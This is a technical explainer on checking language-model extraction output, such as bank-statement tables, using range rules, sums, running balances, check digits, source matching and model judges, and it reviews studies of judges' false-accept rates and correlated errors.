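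In the comparison of six implementations, 642 of the 1,194 valid invoice and complaint extractions scored below 0.99, as did 370 of 609 valid policy answers but only 9 of 737 valid summaries. Nobody had reviewed the automatic scoring, so these are counts of suspected errors. The counts also depend on the scoring rule, and the low count for summaries may mean that the rule is lenient.

The overall validity of 68.4% is a poor measure of the model, because three implementations reached at least 99.8% and the other three stayed below 39%. The results don't support a ranking of the frameworks either. The version without a framework produced valid output in 38.8% of the main runs but in 100% of a small follow-up test. Each case ran three times, and on three of the five tasks this version's rate was exactly 33.3%. A technical fault in two of the three repeats seems more likely than a model that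 often writes bad JSON.

### Does enforcing a format harm reasoning?

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, reported that models reasoned significantly worse when they had to answer in a format such as JSON. But they found that the effect depended on the task, and JSON mode helped Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of medical diagnoses, perhaps because a fixed list of answers prevents some mistakes in choosing one.

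The first prominent reply was Kurt's *Say What You Mean*, written for .txt, which has a commercial interest in the outcome. An independent review, dylancastillo.co's *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, found the reply convincing for one model, Llama 3 8B. Most of that model's performance loss came from poor prompts, unfair comparisons and the misuse of a second model to extract the answers. The review still concluded that structured outputs can hurt performance.

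Work from 2025 describes both a limitation and a benefit of constraining a model's output. Nguyen and colleagues cite a proof by Banerjee and colleagues that a restrictive grammar with no room for reasoning limits what a model can compute. Tenckhoff and colleagues cite results from JSONSchemaBench, a test on real-world schemas, showing that constrained decoding can improve accuracy.

Lee and colleagues then separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. They tested ten models on mathematics, science, logic puzzles and writing, in four formats. For the six open models, asking for the format lowered accuracy on the three reasoning tasks by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing it by masking lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Three newer closed models did almost as well as before when the prompt only asked for a format, but one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, did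 much worse when the provider enforced a format other than JSON. Letting the models reason freely first and format the answer afterwards recovered most of the loss.

*Constrained Decoding* disputes even the small drop in performance attributed to masking. When Nguyen and colleagues kept the prompt and expected format the same, constrained decoding matched or beat free generation across their tests. In one task, the model had to join the last letters of several names, and a second model then extracted the answer from the finished reasoning. Constraining the extraction raised accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 points for all six models listed.

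The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies score badly formatted answers differently. Nguyen and colleagues count a correct answer as wrong if software can't extract it, so enforcing the format raises the score. Lee and colleagues search the text for the answer when parsing fails and use a model to judge the mathematics, so a correct but badly formatted answer still counts. Nguyen and colleagues' proof also assumes that the reasoning is already fixed, and they accept that constraining the reasoning itself can help or hurt.

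Accuracy can fall sharply when a schema is enforced. In one test in *The Constraint Tax* (2026), a study of small models, all outputs were valid with and without an enforced tool-call schema, but the share that led to the correct action was 91.5% without enforcement and 48.0% with it. Every failure under the enforced schema included a wrong duration in minutes. The two conditions differed in how the output was requested as well as in the decoder, so the test can't show whether masking caused the drop. Another small model, SmolLM2, became more accurate under enforcement because it had often failed to produce valid JSON without it.

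For a task that needs reasoning, the safest design is to constrain only the final answer. An earlier paper by Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) does this in a single pass. The model writes freely until it produces a trigger that switches the constraint on. Copying dates and amounts from a bank statement takes little reasoning, so the bookkeeper risks less accuracy by enforcing a format. When Singh and colleagues enforced the schema on meeting transcripts, the change in value accuracy ranged from −0.7 to +3.3 points.

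### Bounding how often a model breaks a rule

Validation and constrained decoding deal with one output at a time. *BEAVER* instead verifies a model before anyone uses it. For a given prompt, it calculates lower and upper bounds on the probability that the model's response satisfies a deterministic rule, such as "the output parses".

The method starts with bounds of 0 and 1 on the probability that a response passes the rule, then builds a tree of possible responses. At each step, it takes the most probable response it hasn't yet processed. If that response is unfinished, the method adds every possible next token, and if it is finished, the method applies the rule. Suppose the finished responses that pass have a total probability of 90%, those that fail have 4%, and the remaining 6% is unresolved. The true probability of passing is then between 90% and 96%. These bounds hold whenever the search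 stops, whereas a sample of 100 responses gives only an estimate and may miss rare failures.

The published tests cover leaked email addresses, insecure code and toxic language in five open models, not output formats. On 300 prompts designed to provoke toxic text, the average lower and upper bounds on the probability of a non-toxic response were 68.4% and 90.8% for Qwen3-4B, and 2.2% and 23.7% for Llama 3.3 70B. In the code and toxicity tests, checking each prompt took about two minutes, with responses limited to 32 tokens.

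The bookkeeper could use this method to find out how often the laptop model would produce a malformed row for a particular line of a statement, but a whole table of 48 rows would be far too long for it. The result would apply only to that prompt and to unconstrained sampling at temperature 1. The method also requires access to the model's token probabilities, which rules out most remote models.

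## What can be caught by range rules, counts and comparison with the source?

A schema can accept a wrong value, such as 1.24 euros instead of 1,240. Semantic checks can catch such errors by comparing each value with a permitted range, another field, a printed total or the source text. Each comparison misses errors that don't affect its result.

The bookkeeper's statement covers March 2026. It has 48 rows, an opening balance of 2,310.40 euros and a closing balance of 1,874.15. With payments out counted as negative, the amounts must add up to 1,874.15 − 2,310.40 = −436.25.

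### Date and value ranges

Every date in the table should fall between 1 and 31 March 2026. Suppose a wrong date were equally likely to be any of the other 364 days of 2026. Since 334 of those days are outside March, a range rule would catch about 92% of date errors.

Real errors follow patterns, so the share that a range rule catches depends on which errors the model makes. A rule that accepts only dates in March misses a "14" misread as "11", because the date is still in March, but it catches a swap of day and month that turns 5 March into 3 May. If nine in ten wrong dates are misread days within March and the rest are swaps, the rule catches 10% of the errors. It would catch about 92% if the wrong dates were spread evenly over the year.

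Checking row order catches some misread days. If the bank lists transactions by date, a row dated 11 March can't come between rows dated 13 and 15 March, so the check would catch a 14 misread as 11 but not a 14 misread as 15.

The range for amounts usually comes from earlier statements. Limits of −5,000 and 5,000 euros would let 1.24 through. Limits for each payee are tighter. If the landlord has received 850 euros every month for two years, a rent of 85 euros fails, but the correct amount after a rent increase fails too. The date rule also produces false alarms, because a card payment made on 28 February may appear on the March statement under its original date.

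### Relations between fields

Some errors show up only when code compares two fields. If a statement has separate columns for money in and money out, each row should have an amount in exactly one of them. *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025) similarly requires the net amount, the tax and any rounding to add up to the gross amount. The extraction tool in that study passed 93% of its consistency checks and got 94% of the fields right. These figures are close, but they measure different things, so a pass rate can't be used as a measure of accuracy.

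Hemmer, Coustaty and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents*, show that most outputs that pass automatic checks can still contain errors. They linked 53 fields of invoices and receipts by arithmetic rules and required at least one line item, a net or gross total, and a tax rate between 0 and 1. One of their models, Pixtral 12B, had no training on the receipts. For one collection of receipts, 44% of its outputs passed the checks on format, source text and arithmetic, but only 4.5% of those were completely right.

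A rule runs only if all its fields have values. If the model extracts the line items but no totals, code calculates the totals from the items, so the sums agree automatically. A model that extracts less therefore has fewer chances to fail. A stricter system would count a skipped rule as a failure whenever the document should contain the missing field.

The rules also allowed a difference of 0.5% for rounding. On the bookkeeper's statement, 0.5% of 436.25 euros is about 2.18 euros, so a missing two-euro bank fee could pass the check. Bank balances don't need this tolerance, and code can add the amounts in whole cents.

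### Check digits

An IBAN, the international form of a bank account number, contains two check digits. To test it, code moves the first four characters to the end, replaces each letter with a number (A = 10, B = 11, up to Z = 35) and divides the result by 97. The remainder must be 1. Getting a single digit wrong or swapping two different neighbouring digits always changes the remainder. About one in 97 numbers made up at random would pass.

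A valid IBAN in the wrong place still passes the check-digit test. For example, a model might copy the account holder's IBAN from the top of the statement into a row as the payee's. Comparing the two fields would catch this error. Dates and amounts have no check digits, so they need other checks.

### Sums and running balances

The 48 amounts must add up to −436.25, and misreading a single amount usually breaks this sum. The size of the difference can help find the error. If the amounts add up to −390.45, the table is missing 45.80 euros of payments, so the bookkeeper can look for a payment of that amount on the statement. A difference of exactly twice an amount suggests a wrong sign. Swapping two neighbouring digits changes the total by a multiple of nine cents, as when 54.00 becomes 45.00.

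A sum misses errors that cancel out, including two amounts swapped between rows. Code can catch these swaps when the bank prints the balance after each transaction, as many do, because each balance must equal the previous one plus the deposit or minus the payment in that row. Suppose the first payment is 240.00 to the camera shop, leaving 2,070.40, and the second is 35.60 to a stationer, leaving 2,034.80. If the model swaps the amounts, code calculates 2,310.40 − 35.60 = 2,274.80 for the first row, but the statement shows 2,070.40. If the model swaps the two payees instead, the amounts and balances are still correct and the check passes.

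Totals used to check a model's output have to come from the source. In *FinBalance*, Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) asked six models to turn bundles of invoices, statements and contracts into bookkeeping entries and a balance sheet. Grok-4.3 supplied only 40% of the expected entries, but its balance sheet largely agreed with the entries it did supply. Comparing a model's totals with its own entries would therefore miss most of what it left out.

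Aggarwal, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Information Extraction From Fiscal Documents Using LLMs*, used printed totals to check a model's reading of budget tables from the Indian state of Karnataka, which run to over a thousand pages. The tables have totals at several levels, and some totals appear in two tables. Sums within a table passed 1,304 of 1,634 checks (80%), while totals that appear in two tables matched in 648 of 677 (96%). The lower pass rate for sums is unsurprising, because a single wrong item makes a sum fail, whereas the comparison involves only one total from each table.

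Failed checks help a person find possible errors. One failure report listed a total on page 3 that didn't add up in two of the four yearly columns, which leaves only a few figures to check. The pass rates don't measure what share of the figures was right, because no correct version of these tables existed.

### Row counts

If the model drops one of 48 rows, the count is 47. If it also duplicates another row, the count is correct, and only the sum can reveal the error, if the dropped and duplicated amounts differ.

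A count can be nearly right even when some records are wrong or missing. *HUGO-CS* (2026) describes a dataset of experiments on cold spray (a method of coating surfaces with metal powder), which a language model extracted from research articles. On 20 articles that people had also labelled, the model extracted 77 experiments against a true count of 80. Only 69 of the 77 matched, so 11 experiments were missing and 8 were extra.

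The expected row count has to come from a source other than the model. A model that skips a row at a page break may well skip it again when asked how many rows the statement has. Some banks print the number of transactions or offer a file export that code can count. Otherwise, code can count the lines in the PDF's text that start with a date and end with an amount. This method makes errors too, for example when a long payee name wraps onto a second line, but they are largely unrelated to the model's.

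*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) applies this idea to a collection of almost 12,000 legal multiple-choice questions in PDF tables. A table parser extracted the questions, and a separate program that shared no code with it then rebuilt the rows and columns from the ruled lines on the page. The two agreed on the text, options and answer for 99.5% of a sample of 200 questions.

The parser also failed to read the question number in 942 cases, and a simple program would have merged each of those questions with its neighbour. The researchers separated them by looking for a new question text in the middle of a list of options, then confirmed that no number occurred twice within a document. Numbering is a useful check on any list because a gap shows where an item is missing, which a count alone doesn't show.

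### Searching for values in the source

Searching the source for each extracted value catches invented values, but not values that appear in the source and were assigned to the wrong field. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* reduces this weakness by scoring an amount beside the label "Amount Due:" higher than the same amount elsewhere on the page.

Approximate matching suits names better than amounts. The texts 1,874.15 and 1,874.75 share seven of their eight characters, so a rule that accepts 85% similarity treats them as the same. For the same reason, high similarity over a whole table reveals little about how many amounts are right. *AI-BAAM* (Ng, Chu and colleagues, 2025) reports an average similarity of about 98% for its best method of extracting transactions from Malaysian bank statements. A table could reach that score and still have a wrong digit in several rows.

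Checks on names need some tolerance, but tolerance can also let errors through. *ExtractBench* (2026), a test of document extraction, includes a poorly scanned list of 250 parties in a bankruptcy case. One system turned "ALTO NORTHPOINT, LP" into "ALTONORTHPOINT,LP". An exact search would reject this version, while a search that ignores spaces would accept it.

How well source matching works can depend on how much the model has been trained. Hemmer and colleagues tested Ministral 8B on CORD, a collection of receipts. Before training, the model got no receipt completely right, and source matching rejected 24% of its outputs. After training on CORD, the model still got 26% of receipts wrong, but source matching rejected none of those errors. They all used text that appeared on the receipt, so the check had a false-accept rate β of 100%.

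The search can also reject correct outputs. On a second collection, SROIE, the trained model got 16.9% of receipts completely right. The search kept 61.1% of all outputs, and 19.7% of those were right, or about 12% of the total, so it rejected nearly three in ten of the correct outputs. One likely cause is that the search needs an exact match with the receipt's text, while the scoring compares numbers after conversion.

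Matching whole rows is stronger than searching for single values. Code checks that the date, payee and amount of a row appear together on one line of the statement, matches each line to only one row, and reports any line left over. This catches swaps, duplicates and dropped rows. However, the statement may print "CARD 4411 FOTO KLEIN BERLIN" where the table should say "Foto Klein", so this method needs rules for each bank and produces more false alarms.

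### Which errors get through

The table applies the checks to the March statement. "Row match" means each row matches exactly one line of the statement's text, with no lines left over.

| Error | Date range | Count | Sum | Running balance | Row match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date in another month | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Wrong day in March | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |
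| Misread amount | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Dropped row | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| One row dropped, another duplicated | Missed | Missed | Caught unless the amounts match | Caught | Caught |
| Two amounts swapped | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Two payees swapped | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Wrong amount in the scanned text | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught | Missed |
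| Wrong category | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The running balance catches every error in this table that the count or the sum catches, so those two checks matter mainly for statements without printed balances. None of the checks catches a wrong category.

The table doesn't give a β, because β depends on how often each error occurs. In the 480 ordinary cases in *FinBalance*, Gemini 3 Flash linked 3,890 entries to the wrong documents, left out 1,033 and added 584 that didn't belong. It made only 202 arithmetic errors. Even a perfect check of the arithmetic alone would have missed most of these errors. The same rules can therefore work well for one model and badly for another.

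### When the source is misread or contradicts itself

All these comparisons depend on software having read the document correctly. If optical character recognition (OCR), which turns a scanned page into text, misreads 83.00 as 33.00, a model that works from the text will copy 33.00, and the source search will find that amount in the text and accept it. If the model can also see the page image and writes 83.00, the search will reject the correct amount because it isn't in the text.

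Even a PDF that was never scanned can contain the wrong text. Aggarwal and colleagues found that the regional language in their files was often stored in a faulty encoding that looked right only on screen. They converted every page to an image and had the model read the images instead.

When a total doesn't agree, the fault may lie in the extraction, the OCR or the document itself. The bookkeeper can find out in three steps:

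1. Run the running-balance check on the OCR text, without using the model's table. If the text passes, the model made the error. If it fails, the failing row is the one to reread.
2. Read that row by another route, such as a different OCR program, a sharper scan or the bank's own export.
3. If the readings agree and the numbers still don't add up, keep the printed values, record the contradiction and give the document to a person.

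Some receipts would fail the rules even if they were extracted perfectly. After Hemmer and colleagues corrected the labels for their two receipt collections, 3.5% and 4.5% of the receipts still broke at least one rule. The most common cause was confusion between decimal points and commas. Some receipts were partly unreadable or had discounts that the rules couldn't express, and the seller had added up a few wrongly.

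Asking a model to correct its totals can hide a contradiction. Tumpati and colleagues built 230 cases with deliberate conflicts, such as two different closing balances. Across six models and 1,380 attempts, the models detected a contradiction 1,110 times and identified the right kind 994 times. In a smaller test, three models received automatic feedback on how their balance sheets differed from their own entries and could revise once. The share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points, but the share of contradictions the models identified fell by 13, 17 and 52 points.

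That smaller test had only 23 contradictory cases, so the drops amount to 3, 4 and 12 cases. The smallest drop was not statistically significant. The risk is still worth avoiding, because a model given only the size of a gap may close it by changing a correct number. Checking the documents for contradictions before asking for a revision reduces that risk.

### Learning checks from labelled errors

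Someone usually writes these rules by hand. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *AutoPyVerifier*, have a language model write them from examples instead:

1. The model receives a task description and past outputs labelled as right or wrong, and writes several small sets of checks in Python.
2. Software runs each set on the labelled outputs and picks the most promising one. Its formula rewards agreement with the labels, sets that it has rarely tried and sets that get more than half of both the right and the wrong outputs right. It penalises large sets.
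3. The model examines up to ten false accepts and ten false alarms and explains what went wrong.
4. In a second call, the model writes up to three revised sets.
5. After 20 rounds of revision, the software returns the set that agrees best with the labels. The final sets contain between one and six checks.

The four test tasks were competition mathematics (AIME), programming (LiveCodeBench), multi-step calls to software functions (ComplexFuncBench) and following precise instructions (IFBench). GPT-4.1 produced the labelled outputs. The scores are F1 values, which penalise both false accepts and false alarms, and 100 means perfect agreement with the labels. The table gives the best final set for each task.

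| Task | F1 before revision | F1 after revision | F1 on another model's outputs | GPT-4.1 accuracy, without and with the checks as tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 38.8 | 80.1 | 74.8 | 36.7% → 43.3% |
| LiveCodeBench | 47.4 | 79.6 | 78.7 | 39.0% → 42.9% |
| ComplexFuncBench | 55.6 | 96.4 | 74.3 | 61.7% → 63.3% |
| IFBench | 29.4 | 81.5 | 79.5 | 34.7% → 51.7% |

Some of the gains look larger than they are because the starting sets were poor. GPT-4.1 solved 22 of the 60 AIME problems, so a check that rejects every answer would score 38.8 if F1 is the average of the scores for right and wrong outputs. Three of the five models' starting sets scored exactly that. On IFBench, GPT-5.4 mini improved from 25.7 to 39.5, which is the change that switching from accepting everything to rejecting everything would produce. A learned check therefore needs separate figures for β and φ.

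The scores after revision also come from the same labelled outputs that guided the search, so they probably overstate how well the checks work. The outputs from another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, are a better test, although the problems are the same. A language model extracts the fields that the Python code examines, so the process as a whole isn't deterministic. The best set of checks for AIME compares the answer with a reference answer, which a real system wouldn't have for a new problem.

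Some of the learned rules are sensible but incomplete. One rejects a travel assistant's final answer if the last function call returned an error. Another looks in code for words such as "maybe" and "probably", which may be more common in wrong programs but can also appear in correct ones. A bookkeeper could try the method on past table errors, but should keep some labelled statements out of the search and test the finished rules on them.

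### Real words in the wrong place

Checking a value against a list of known values has a similar limit. Tichý, Marklová and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation*, had models find the dictionary form of 2,846 words from Old English homilies. A validator looked up each answer in a dictionary, taking part of speech into account. If the answer wasn't there, the validator sent the model up to 30 similar entries and prompted it again.

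Over 13 runs, the models made 36,998 predictions, and the validator changed or queried 3,418 of them. This corrected 2,715 wrong answers and made 220 correct ones wrong. Accuracy rose in every run, by a median of 6.5 percentage points. Simple spelling adjustments by code made 560 of the corrections and turned only one correct answer into a wrong one.

The validator can't determine which of two real words fits the sentence. The Old English *þa*, for example, belongs under *se* when it means "the" or "those" and under *þa* when it means "then", but the validator may accept either because both are in the dictionary. It also rejected some correct answers, including *mann*, because the dictionary lacked them. Some reference labels were wrong as well. Three instances of *fet*, meaning "feet", had the label for "vessel".

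A list of known payees has the same strengths and weaknesses for the bookkeeper. It catches a misspelt name, accepts another client's name in the wrong row, and rejects every new payee until someone adds it.

### Estimating β and φ for a rule

To estimate how well a rule works, the bookkeeper needs past outputs and a gold label for each, meaning a correct answer established independently of the system. Running the rule on these outputs gives four counts. Converting the figures that Hemmer and colleagues report for the trained model on CORD gives the following result per 100 receipts:

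| | Passes the rules | Fails the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction right | 71 | 3 |
| Extraction wrong | 14 | 12 |

β is therefore 14/26, or about 54%, and φ is 3/74, or about 4%. Both refer to whole receipts and could look quite different for single fields.

Only the wrong outputs count towards β, so a large sample can still give a poor estimate if it contains few of them. With 26 wrong outputs, the 95% confidence interval for β runs from about 35% to 71%. Finding no errors in a sample also doesn't prove that there are none elsewhere. *From Chaos to Clarity* (2026), a study of data extraction from medical papers, gives the same warning about fields that were 100% correct in its reviewed sample. If a rule catches all 30 wrong outputs in a test, its true β could still be almost 10%.

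When errors are rare, labelling every output wastes effort. Suppose a rule passes 9,400 of 10,000 rows and fails 600. The bookkeeper labels all 600 failures and finds that 400 are wrong and 200 are correct. The bookkeeper then labels a random sample of 500 passed rows and finds 5 errors. That 1% rate suggests about 94 errors among all 9,400 passed rows. β, the share of wrong rows that the rule passes, is then 94/494, or 19%. φ, the share of correct rows that it fails, is 200/9,506, or about 2%. Because the estimate of β rests on only five sampled errors, β could plausibly be between 7% and 35%.

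Measuring the combined false-accept rate (β) of several rules requires running them together on the same labelled outputs. Multiplying their separate rates works only if the rules miss errors independently, and the count and the sum don't, because both catch the same dropped rows. If the sum misses 40% of errors and the count misses 90%, multiplication gives a combined β of 36%. But if the sum catches everything the count does, the true β is 40%.

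## How well can a model check another model's output?

Range rules, totals and source searches can't catch a wrong category, because the statement doesn't list categories. Another model can read the row and judge that a dentist's bill is probably private. But in one set of measurements from 2026, such judges accepted between 5% and 55% of the wrong answers they checked, so a judge's error rate matters as much as the first model's.

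### Four signals and their costs

| Signal | Extra cost per output | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Almost none, if the provider reveals them | How expected the text was |
| Agreement between repeated samples | One full generation per extra sample | How stable the answer is |
| A second model as judge | One call that reads the source and the output | Whether the output looks right to another model |
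| Scores for single fields | One call for all fields, or one call per field | Which values the judge doubts |

Software usually combines token probabilities by averaging their logarithms over the whole output. In JSON, the brackets and field names are almost certain, so this average hides a single doubtful value. If 199 of 200 tokens have a probability of 99.9% and one digit of an amount has a probability of 30%, the average still corresponds to 99.3% per token. Taking the lowest probability within each value avoids this problem.

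A model can also assign a high probability to a misreading, and a low probability may only mean that the model could have worded the answer differently. Constrained decoding distorts the probabilities further. In one case, masking raised the probability of "business" from 50% to 71%. Some providers don't reveal token probabilities at all, so Goh and Mueller (2026), in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, couldn't test them on GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro.

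The system measures agreement by running the same prompt several times at a temperature above zero and counting how often the answers match. If four of five runs read a payee as "Foto Klein" and one reads "Foto Kleir", agreement is 80%. This works for names and amounts but poorly for summaries, where two correct answers rarely match. It also misses errors that the model makes every time, such as reading a blurred 8 as a 3.

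Sampling a model repeatedly can improve its answers as well as show which ones are doubtful. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested an early version of GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, a public test set of grade-school mathematics problems. It got 76.7% right with one answer per problem. Taking the most common of three answers raised this to 82.5%, and the most common of nine raised it to 88.2%, with about nine times the compute of a single answer.

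Running a judge usually costs less than generating nine samples, but the judge has to read every output. If it runs in the cloud, every row leaves the bookkeeper's laptop, even if none needs escalation.

### How many wrong answers a judge accepts

Rajput and colleagues measured β on mathematics problems with known answers. Small open models from the Qwen2.5 family attempted the problems, and a judge decided whether to accept each solution. The judge saw the problem and the model's reasoning and answer, but not the correct answer. This matches real use, where nobody has the correct answer. The researchers used it only to count the judge's mistakes.

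| First model | Judge | Problems | β (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | gpt-4o-mini | GSM8K | 12% (8–17%) |
| Qwen2.5 14B | gpt-4o-mini | GSM8K | 55% (44–66%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | gpt-4o-mini | Hard MATH | 42% (32–53%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | gpt-5-mini | Hard MATH | 9% (4–17%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | gpt-4.1 | Hard MATH | 5% (2–12%) |

The sizes are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. "Hard MATH" means the two hardest levels of another public test set. When gpt-4o-mini judged GSM8K answers, β rose with the size of the first model and then levelled off, with no clear difference between the 7B, 14B and 32B models.

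Rajput and colleagues attribute the rise to subtler errors, which are harder for the same judge to catch. The models also fail on different problems: the 0.5B model gets many easy ones wrong, which the judge can solve, while the 14B model's errors are more likely to be on problems that are hard for the judge too. Either way, replacing the laptop model with a better one can raise β even if the judge stays the same, so the old figure no longer applies.

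A higher β doesn't necessarily mean that more errors reach the user. If a weak model gets 60 of 100 problems wrong and the judge accepts 12% of those wrong answers, about seven errors get through. If a better model gets 10 wrong and the judge accepts 55% of them, five or six get through.

On the hard problems, gpt-4.1 missed few errors but escalated 46% of the answers, although only 39% were wrong. In a sample of 200 problems, that is 78 wrong answers and 92 escalations. With a β (the share of wrong answers missed) of 5%, about 74 of the escalated answers were wrong and 18 were correct, which makes φ (the share of correct answers escalated) about 15%. Rajput and colleagues conclude that a strong judge cancels the savings a cascade is meant to bring. But even a perfect judge would have escalated 39% of these answers. Most of the escalations therefore come from the small model's errors, and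 false alarms account for about nine of the 46 percentage points.

These figures come from a preprint by a small company, AltSlate Labs, and the models are old by the standards of late 2026. Each β is based on only about 70 to 170 wrong answers, so the intervals are wide. The tests cover only mathematics, where a judge can redo the calculation, which it can't do for a question such as what a camera was for. The paper also describes separate experiments on retraining small models, each run only once, but this doesn't affect the figures here because measuring β involved no training.

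### Trust scores for single fields

A verdict on a whole invoice doesn't tell a reviewer which of its 20 fields to look at. Goh and Mueller work at Cleanlab, a company that develops software for finding errors in data and model outputs. Goh and Mueller present a method called CONSTRUCT that gives each field a trust score between 0 and 1. It makes five calls to a judge at the same time:

1. One call argues why the output might be wrong and then scores the whole output.
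2. Two calls score every field. One uses numbers from 0 to 100, and the other uses five ratings from "Certain" to "Likely Incorrect".
3. Two calls list the doubtful fields and then score the whole output. A listed field gets 0.1 and every other field gets 0.9.

Software averages the four scores for each field. For the whole document, it averages the three overall scores with two more that it calculates from the field scores in step 2. It calculates those two using the harmonic mean, which is the number of fields divided by the sum of 1/score. If three fields score 0.95 and one scores 0.05, the ordinary mean is 0.73, but the harmonic mean is 0.17. One doubtful field therefore lowers the score sharply, which is appropriate because one wrong field makes the document wrong.

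The tests used outputs from five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on four datasets: financial news, personal data in 56 categories, insurance claims and data tables. GPT-4.1 mini was the judge in every test. The main measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong output gets a lower trust score than a randomly chosen correct one. AUROC is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking.

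For whole documents, CONSTRUCT had the highest AUROC on every dataset with every model. For single fields, it beat both a judge that scored all fields in one call and a more expensive judge that made a separate call for each field. Average token probabilities worked well for some models and badly for others. Leaving out any one of the five calls lowered CONSTRUCT's AUROC by 3.2% to 5.7%, and adding a sixth raised it by less than 1%.

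Cleanlab was testing its own method, CONSTRUCT, and some of the advantage may come from the wording of the prompts. CONSTRUCT's prompts tell the judge to look for errors, whereas the competing judges' prompt told them to consider helpfulness, depth and creativity as well as accuracy. AUROC also measures only how well the scores rank outputs. It doesn't give β or φ, which depend on the score below which the system escalates an output.

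Goh and Mueller write that the scores let companies review 1% to 5% of cases by hand and automate the rest. On Goh and Mueller's own datasets, between 23% and 74% of documents had at least one wrong field, depending on the model and task. Reviewing 5% of all the documents would miss most of the wrong ones, even with a perfect ranking. The companies' tasks may be easier, or a wrong field may matter less to them.

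The paper's examples show where a judge is worth using. In one, a model extracts the date and amount from an invoice for $1,530.00 dated 12 February 2024, and returns 2024-02-31 and 1530.50. The judge catches both errors, but a date parser and a search of the source would also catch them, using very little compute.

In another example, a model extracted "us" as a location from the sentence "Crestview could sell its stake in us". A source search would accept it because the word is in the text. The judge identified it as a pronoun and gave the field a score of 0.19. The judge also caught an error in which "sex" was extracted from "sex education seminar" as a person's sex. No practical rule covers all such cases. The judge gave a higher score, 0.75, to "NE Northeast", which should have been "Northeast".

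Goh and Mueller also found that every public benchmark they reviewed for this kind of task had many wrong or inconsistent labels. In one, the date of an examination, 18/01/1960, was labelled as a date of birth. In another, the end date of a lease was labelled "five years". If a label is wrong, a judge that accepts the correct value appears to have made a false accept. Goh and Mueller corrected two existing datasets and wrote two new ones before running their tests.

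### Does it help to use a judge from another family?

A common recommendation is to pair a model with a judge from a different developer, so that the two don't share weaknesses. *Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested such pairs on instructions for a laboratory robot. Seven models from the GPT and Llama families translated 30 written protocols for ELISA, a test that detects substances with antibodies. A judge compared each translation with the original and sent back a list of errors, and the translating model had up to three attempts.

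Three judges assessed each translation in separate runs. Accuracy hardly changed when GPT-5 or Llama 4 Maverick judged its own translations, but it rose for all seven models when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge. GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 4 Maverick went from getting about 40% of the parameters right to getting between 70% and 80% right, while GPT-5 had little room to improve because it already got 99.8% right.

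Using a judge from a different model family doesn't by itself explain this, because Llama 4 Maverick also failed to help the GPT models and GPT-5 failed to help the Llama models. Choi and colleagues therefore credit Claude's ability as a judge and say that the other two passed outputs too readily. But that can't fully explain the results either, because GPT-5 rejected many outputs and its feedback didn't lead to better ones. With GPT-5 as the judge, between 40% and 95% of the smaller models' protocols still failed after three attempts. Claude never translated any protocols, so the study can't show whether it would have caught its own errors.

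### When two judges make the same errors

Suppose two judges each accept 20% of wrong rows and reject 2% of correct ones, and a row must pass both. In the earlier batch of 1,000 rows, 50 were wrong and 950 were correct. How much the second judge helps depends on whether the two judges make the same mistakes:

| | Independent errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Combined β | 20% × 20% = 4% | 20% |
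| Wrong rows that pass | 2 | 10 |
| Combined φ | 1 − 0.98² ≈ 4% | 2% |
| Correct rows that fail | 38 | 19 |

If two judges make identical errors, the second doubles the cost without changing the result. Real judges' errors fall between independent and identical. Both judges accept a share β² + ρβ(1 − β) of the wrong rows, where β is the share each accepts on its own and ρ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). With a ρ of 0.56, this is about 13%, so six or seven of the 50 wrong rows pass.

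That value of ρ comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses to a prompt. Each model was right in 91% to 93% of 400 cases, but the models made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Two independent judges who are each wrong 8% of the time would both be wrong in 0.6% of cases. At 7.7 times that rate, both would be wrong in about 5%. ρ may be different for the bookkeeper's rows, because accepting or rejecting one output isn't the same task as choosing between two.

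Hossain and colleagues convert the correlation, ρ, into an effective number of independent judges, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the actual number of judges. The three strong models count as 1.4 judges. Ten judges made from five small open models, with two prompts each, had a ρ of 0.21 and count as about 3.5. This figure measures the statistical evidence in their votes, so it doesn't mean three or four of the judges could replace all ten.

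Adding weaker judges increases the number of independent votes but doesn't always improve decisions. A group of six strong and five small models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right in 91.5% of cases, compared with 93.3% for three strong models alone. On a second set of 300 cases about safety, the three strong models averaged 71% accuracy, while their majority vote was right only 68% of the time.

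Evidence is mixed on whether models from the same developer share more errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors correlate more strongly between accurate models and between models from the same developer. In the newer test, accurate judges also shared more errors, but the correlation was about the same across providers (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40). Even a different type of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised "decision model", and that running the two in sequence brought only small gains.

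For the bookkeeper, a balance test and one model judge are likely to catch more errors than two model judges would, because the balance test doesn't depend on a model's judgment.

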